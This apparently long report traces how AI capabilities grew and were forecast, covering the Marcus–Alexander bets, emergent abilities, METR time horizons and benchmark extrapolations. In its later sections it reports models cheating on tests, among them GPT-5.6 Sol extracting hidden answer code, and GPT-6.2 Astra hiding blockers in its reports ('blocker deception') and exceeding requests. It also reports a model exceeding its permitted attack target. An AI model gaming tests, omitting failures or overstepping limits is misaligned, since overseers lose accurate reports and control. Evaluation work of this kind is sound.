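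Marcus argued that predicting words is only part of understanding them. A person who reads about the trophies keeps track of what is on the table, whereas GPT-2 only predicted that a number was likely to come next. In his view, more text would make its sentences more fluent without giving it a model of the world. He called GPT-2 a huge test of the old idea that a mind can learn everything from experience, and said that "so far it has failed". He thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

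In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, he reported that it got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly he marked them. Marcus had later published failures of the original GPT-3, and on six of those the newer version scored 4.5. Alexander also thought that some of the prompts were unfair. GPT-2 and the newer model both answered that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, which is plausible because Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the person's most likely first language, the newer model gave English.

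Alexander's larger argument was that a list of mistakes can't show where improvement will stop. The human brain is about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, by an estimate he called irresponsible. If each model reasons better than the last and all of them are much smaller than a brain, their failures are weak evidence that a larger model would fail too. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. People don't take the child's mistakes as evidence that five-year-olds lack some essential part of the mind.

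Marcus offered a bet: given free access to GPT-4, he and his colleague Ernest Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. Astral Codex Ten gives his own forecasts instead:

| Alexander's forecast in 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% |
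| By 2030, a language model with few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance one that beats a ten-year-old | 66% |
| The first AGI descends in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| The same, without the built-in symbolic systems that Marcus favours | 66% |
| The same, with no further change of paradigm beyond such things as sensors and a longer input | 40% |

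The claim in the last row is the closest to the view that size is enough, and Alexander thought it less likely than not. He and Marcus therefore agreed more than their posts suggest. They disagreed most about how much one can infer from a model's failures about its successors.

Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 on the progress of image generators, which in 2022 mixed up the parts of a description. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real model of the world. They agreed on five such descriptions. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model could get at least three completely right, with ten attempts at each.

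In September 2022, three months into the bet, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) declared victory with Google's Imagen and credited "simple scaling and normal progress". The claim was premature, as professional evaluators accepted Imagen's results for only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted DALL-E 3's results for two. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five in June 2025, and Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed the win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but objected that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and announced both victories without consulting him, and Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour.

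Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, also accepted that Alexander had won, but disputed that GPT-4o could now reliably build a scene from its parts. He asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He added that developers could have trained on the bet's five descriptions, which had been public for three years. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new descriptions of similar difficulty, but admitted that it still failed on a much more complicated one. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

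Marcus's particular examples have not held up well. In 2020 he told GPT-2 that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and it wrote that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost. A reader who tried this on a current model in 2025 got the right conclusion, that Peter loves Susan. Marcus's claim that one can always find new failures has held up much better, and it can be true even if models overcome the old ones. Whether a model can do a given job depends on how often it fails at that job, and lists of failures, old or new, don't show that.

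The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and said that even if it did, this would not show that it was approaching general intelligence. He may be right, but his position makes the dispute very hard to settle with any test. Pinker also wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article, except to show how well it could imitate one. That claim quickly went out of date.

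### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities "emergent" if larger models have them and smaller ones lack them, and concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict them. In few-shot tests of these abilities, models typically score at the level of guessing up to some size and well above it after that. According to a reader's comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 post, Google's PaLM seemed to show a jump on around 25% of BIG-bench tasks.

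Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a test which gives credit only for a perfect answer can show a sudden jump even if the model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly. For example, if an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵.

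| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

If a model must get all five digits of an answer right, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to its score, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. Someone who looked only at the score for whole answers would think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic. Taking the logarithm of the score removes this distortion, since ln(p⁵) = 5 ln(p), where p is the accuracy per digit. OpenAI used the logarithm of the success rate when it forecast GPT-4's programming score. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

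Nostalgebraist describes a similar small experiment in an unfinished draft. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" for every American president, and that models learn the presidents' order at about 3 billion. He gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of the presidents and looked at the probabilities they assigned to each next name. The smaller models often ranked a wrong name first, but the right one was frequently among their ten most likely guesses, which suggests they had learned some of the order well before their answers showed it.

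The choice of metric doesn't explain everything, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and a version of the Brier score. The last two are continuous, yet all three stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The paper therefore proposes defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size, as abilities that appear only in models whose loss is below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in small models.

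*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a third view, that the apparently new abilities result from in-context learning, the skill of using examples in the prompt. This is close to nostalgebraist's suspicion that larger models mainly get better at recognising the task. In-context learning would explain why many abilities seem to arrive together, but not how GPT-3 worked out the sums.

As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. Forecasters have reason to track continuous measures, which can give early warning of an ability that exact scoring hides. But an invoice total with four of its five digits correct is useless to a person who needs the right amount, so for that person the jump in exact answers is real. Where even the continuous measures are flat up to a threshold, only results from above the threshold can show where it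 lies.

### Whether anyone tested size alone

The cleanest test of the effect of size is still the one in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text and gave them the same arithmetic problems, so a new training method can't explain the jump in accuracy between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The result shows that scale alone can produce an ability, but not that it can produce every ability.

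Most later comparisons changed several things at once. Alexander called the model that passed Marcus's tests a bigger GPT-3, but Marcus's reply refers to InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by giving GPT-3 post-training on human feedback. Some of the improvement may have come from teaching the model to answer a question instead of continuing a story, and Alexander's rewording of the prompts suggests how much that could matter. The picture bet tested whether the errors would go away, and they did, but it set no conditions on how the winning model was built, so it could not show that size removed them.

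Post-training left GPT-4's average exam score unchanged, so its lead over GPT-3 on such exams is good evidence for Gwern's side, although its pre-training also used better text and methods, not just more parameters. From o1 in 2024 onwards, OpenAI also trained its models to reason at length before answering, so comparing them with GPT-3 no longer tests the effect of size. One LessWrong reader predicted in 2020 that a model 10 to 100 times the size of GPT-3 would almost certainly be able to use calculus and trigonometry to reach conclusions, given a few examples. OpenAI's models can now do far more than that, but nobody outside the company knows how large they are or how they would have done without the extra training.

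This leaves Marcus with a defensible position that is narrower than his original one. In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim in 2022 had been that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve the problems of false statements and reasoning. Developers did add other methods, so the resulting models' success at reasoning does not refute him. But they added them to the kind of model that he had taken in 2020 as a sign to look elsewhere, and anyone who followed that advice would have missed most of the progress since. Gwern's strongest claim, that scale alone is enough, is also unproven. To test it, a developer would have to train a model on plain text with as much compute as the best systems of 2026, leave out the reasoning training, and see which of those systems' abilities were missing.

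## Capability growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI ran something like a small version of that experiment in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5. This was the company's largest model up to then and had the usual post-training for conversation, but OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. The full version of o1, which came out almost three months earlier, did have that training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of many benchmarks into one capability score per model, so their scores allow a comparison:

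| Model | Release | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| o1, high effort | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high effort | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Size did help, since GPT-4.5 scored 0.32 more than GPT-4o. But o1 scored 0.51 more than GPT-4o, and even o1-mini, a cheaper version, scored 2.16, slightly more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not said which model it trained into o1, so these differences are only a rough guide to what reasoning training adds. GPT-5 then combined quick answers with long reasoning, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. For a while, OpenAI seems to have gained more from post-training than from larger pre-training runs. By September 2026 it was crediting both, at least in its announcement of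 GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### What developers added to pre-training

The oldest addition is training on instructions and human feedback. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web pages. Raters then compare several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that this network scores highly. This makes a model much more useful for its size. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Because the method trains the model to please its raters, it can also teach the model to give convincing wrong answers when raters can't spot the errors.

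Writing out its reasoning lets a model do more computation before it answers. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, so a model that has to answer immediately must solve the problem in very few steps. If it writes out intermediate results first, it can use the earlier ones to work out the later ones, as a person does on paper. At first, researchers got models to do this just by changing the prompt. In 2022, a Google team added intermediate steps to the solved examples in PaLM's prompt, which raised the model's score on school math word problems from 18% to 57%.

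*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of GPT-6 Astra without its written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). The model could solve about half of the problems that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra was close to the top of the test's range. With reasoning and tools, the same model can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. The two sets of tasks are different, so the gap can't all be due to written reasoning.

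The reasoning training that began with o1 uses reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This requires a large supply of problems and a program that can mark the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a perfect solution, and the model can pick up useful habits such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. OpenAI's announcement of o1 reported that on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. The method's weakness is that the program checks only the result, so training rewards a model for cheating if that gets its code through the tests.

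OpenAI also found that o1 did better when it used more computation on each answer. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Neither method changed the model's parameters. A reasoning model's benchmark score therefore means little without knowing how much computation was used to reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum effort setting but ties with its rivals at a lower setting.

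Progress can also mean reaching the same score with less computation. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher on coding tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while using a third as many tokens. The two models scored the same on the company's general index.

Agents also need tools and a harness, which is the program that connects the tools to the model. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This lets a model look up facts it would otherwise have to recall, and find mistakes in its code by running it.

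The choice of harness can change a score substantially. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation behind the benchmark recorded the 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system, but 62.7% with its own standard harness.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how much each of these methods contributed to the progress since GPT-4. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster progress since 2024 to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. That spending growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all compute. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was less impressed by the results. Developers had scaled up reinforcement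 learning a great deal by August 2025, yet progress on software tasks was only about 50% faster than before, with no very large jump.

### Putting all benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores hardly differ. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues counted FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest benchmarks they had. They thought the hardest ones were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected their method overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

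No single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, so Ho and colleagues joined many of them together. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test links the two models, and it also links the easy test to the hard one. With enough such links, a computer can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The formula is

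score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps the score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and an α of 4, the formula predicts scores of 2% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, which Ho and colleagues used to fix the scale by setting its difficulty to 0 and its α to 1, it predicts 83% and 93%. The same difference in ability produces a predicted gap of 53 points on the first test and 10 on the second.

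Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave it no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Progress seems to have sped up during that period. The best fit with a single break puts the change in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This evidence is suggestive at best, because when Ho and colleagues tried their method on synthetic data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

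A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI now publishes the scores in different units as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but scored 164 on software, three points below Fable 5.1.

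The index also provides evidence of a more recent speed-up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of this speed-up. The earlier period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 break, so if both changes are real, the pace has doubled a second time.

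Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a measure that, unlike a gain of 0.55 units, has an everyday meaning. It is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. The version METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from seconds to many hours. Each task has clear instructions and a program that marks the result.

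METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks against the clock, typically around four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are fitted numbers. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, which makes the left side zero and log₂(t) equal to a/b. For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln(4), or 1.39, so this horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The two horizons have grown at very similar rates.

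A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of completing a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

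The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
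| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From GPT-2 in 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold per year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days, by METR's estimates of January 2026. METR published an update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year, and a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra. This doubling time fits the table, since going from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to a 40-hour week in 13 months takes about three and a half doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

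The rate depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. The January revision, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

The long tasks are a bigger difficulty. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR needed new tasks before it could say much about GPT-6 Astra. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

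Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend itself could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

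Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. To fit its curve, METR assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. The two Berkeley statisticians instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that some of the apparent leap just after GPT-4 required relatively little improvement.

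Cheating has also become a problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Counting them as successes would be wrong, but counting them all as failures could underestimate a model that can do the tasks without cheating.

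Horizons measured on software tasks don't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's January 2026 notes on the limits of the measure put horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage only about two minutes of real-world coffee-making. Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The people METR times lack a regular employee's background knowledge, so they are slower. Models also do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program runs tests. People nevertheless share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much office work, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises.

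### Mathematics and freelance work

The most striking results are in mathematics. In September 2026 AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by settling whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. In November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

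Mathematics suits these systems unusually well. Problems are stated exactly, and people or a program can check a proof line by line. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of problems and let a model fail a thousand times on a hard one, since a single correct proof is enough. By contrast, a client who orders a product video or a set of floor plans gets one delivery and has to judge it by eye.

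*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on that kind of work by giving them real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The failure rate was still above 95% in April 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A client would still be right to reject most of the work, but a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is strong evidence against the idea that progress is confined to problems with checkable answers.

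Models have done less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like this because nobody can write a program that marks it, and it may take years to learn whether, for example, a choice of research direction was good.

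In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of its capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra shares first place on Epoch AI's index with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second on a separate general index, behind Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and second on hard physics problems. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' index scores are comparable only within one edition. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points in September, but the November comparison implies it scored about 57.

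The model is much less impressive at working out what its user wants. Mowshowitz collected early reactions and found most of them negative. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but misreads requests, does more than the user asked for, and tends to produce what an AI grader would reward. Early complaints are a poor sample because satisfied users have less reason to post, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

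Tests of whether the models respect limits have had mixed results. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the target it was allowed to attack 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. On a benchmark of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the part that covers behavior such as asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. That is about four times the previous best of 9.3%, but still low for behavior that employers take for granted.

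GPT-6.2 Astra is also less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at reporting what went wrong. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". These omissions matter most on long tasks, where the user may read only the final summary. OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce them.

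## Forecasts of benchmark scores and how they turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the most testable forecasts of capability. People were making them within about a year of GPT-3's release, both by extrapolating curves and by pooling judgements, so many can already be checked against actual results.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Later in 2020, Lukas Finnveden asked how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would need to get close to the best possible score on the benchmarks in OpenAI's paper. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he first made the scores comparable. Guessing gets half the answers right on a two-choice test and almost none on a test where the model has to write the answer, so he rescaled every score:

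normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A model that gets 87.5% on a two-choice test has a normalised score of 75% if the maximum is 100%. Finnveden partly guessed the maximum. Where a human score existed, he set it about 5 points above that score. For translation, he found no good data and picked a figure.

He then averaged the scores within each of 11 types of task and gave each type equal weight. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the average type had four or five, so when every benchmark counted equally, GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic made the overall average rise sharply at the end. With equal weight for each type, most of that acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 looked like a normal continuation of the trend from smaller models.

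Finnveden plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the scaling laws of the time was far more than the small ones needed. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so plotting scores against size would have understated the benefit of making models larger. Using loss could also mislead, because it assumes that two models with the same loss are equally good at the tasks, whether they reached that loss through size or through more training text.

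He fitted straight lines and sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise fastest at 50% and then level off. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%. The sigmoids seemed a better middle guess, though perhaps a pessimistic one, because scores so far had shown no sign of levelling off. It is hard to tell from noisy scores in the lower half of an S-curve where the curve will level off. He left one benchmark, ANLI, out of both sets of curves. People had written its questions to fool language models, and even the full GPT-3 was barely better than guessing.

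Finally, Finnveden converted loss into compute and compute into dollars. He used the 2020 scaling law for models with limited text to find the number of parameters and tokens for each loss, then multiplied the two numbers together and by six to get the compute. He assumed a price of one dollar per 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which gives the costs below for 100 and 10,000 times GPT-3's compute.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Would scores be close to the maximum? | Approximate training cost at 2020 prices |
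|---|---|---|
| 100 times | He would be somewhat surprised | $0.1 billion |
| 1,000 times | The least that seemed necessary | $1 billion |
| 10,000 times | Possibly | $10 billion |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | More likely than not | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

He expected better methods to reduce the largest sum to $10–100 billion, even if text became scarcer. He expected cheaper hardware to bring it down further, to $1–10 billion, within five to ten years. For comparison, Google was spending nearly $30 billion a year on research and development. He thought a model with near-maximum scores could easily automate much customer service and routine research assistance, though introducing it might take years. It probably wouldn't be enough to automate most economic activity.

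Finnveden later checked the curves against newer models. In 2022 he added Google's PaLM, which had used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and on average it was on trend. In 2023 he added GPT-4, using an outside estimate that it had taken about 64 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI had published comparable scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graph:

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Compared with the trend |
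|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science questions | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 95.3% | On trend |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | Below |

GPT-4's average score on the four benchmarks was on trend, though Finnveden would have expected a slightly higher one because training methods had improved. Four benchmarks, two of them almost saturated, are a weak test. By 2023 he had also redrawn the graph with the Chinchilla formula, which predicts better scores for the same compute, and had included PaLM in the fit. GPT-4's results therefore confirmed his method more than his 2020 numbers. On ARC and HellaSwag, GPT-4 came close to the maximum score with less than a hundredfold increase in compute, though he had thought that even a hundredfold increase would probably be too little.

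### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI had a big advantage over Finnveden when it predicted GPT-4's performance, because it could train small models by exactly the same method as the large one. Its formula for the loss was

loss = a × C^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own software code, which it had kept out of the training text, and the prediction was very accurate.

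The HumanEval forecast was more useful, since it concerned something a programmer might care about. OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Within a group, it assumed that

−(average of ln(success rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose the left side is 2 for a small model, which means a typical success rate of e⁻², or 14%. If a thousand times the compute halves it to 1, the typical success rate is 37%. Another thousandfold increase should halve it again, to 0.5, for a success rate of 61%.

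OpenAI published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was again very accurate. It reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it made other predictions that failed.

OpenAI admitted that some abilities were still hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can recognize that a bet was good even if it lost. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, and anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did very well.

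Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this kind of forecasting on other companies' models. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 designs, with compute spanning five orders of magnitude. The researchers hid the scores of the largest models, fitted a sigmoid to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. For models with ten times the compute of those in the fit, the average error on whole benchmarks was 6 percentage points. That can be a large error near the top of a benchmark, where a model that scores 94% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 88%.

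Predictions for individual tasks were less reliable. More than half came within 10% of the true score, but a few were far off, especially on multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs some models that score clearly above zero, because otherwise the curve could start rising almost anywhere.

A forecaster without compute figures can predict one benchmark from others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared 77 public models on eight ordinary benchmarks and found that a single measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the differences in their scores. Using a few such measures, they fitted a curve to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks quite precisely. GPT-4's scores were already known, so this tested the method but was not a real forecast.

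All these methods estimate a model's score from its compute or its other scores. To predict when a model will reach a given score, a forecaster must also guess when somebody will build that model and what new techniques they will use.

### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid people to forecast scores by date. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They had to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The results for the first year were:

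| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

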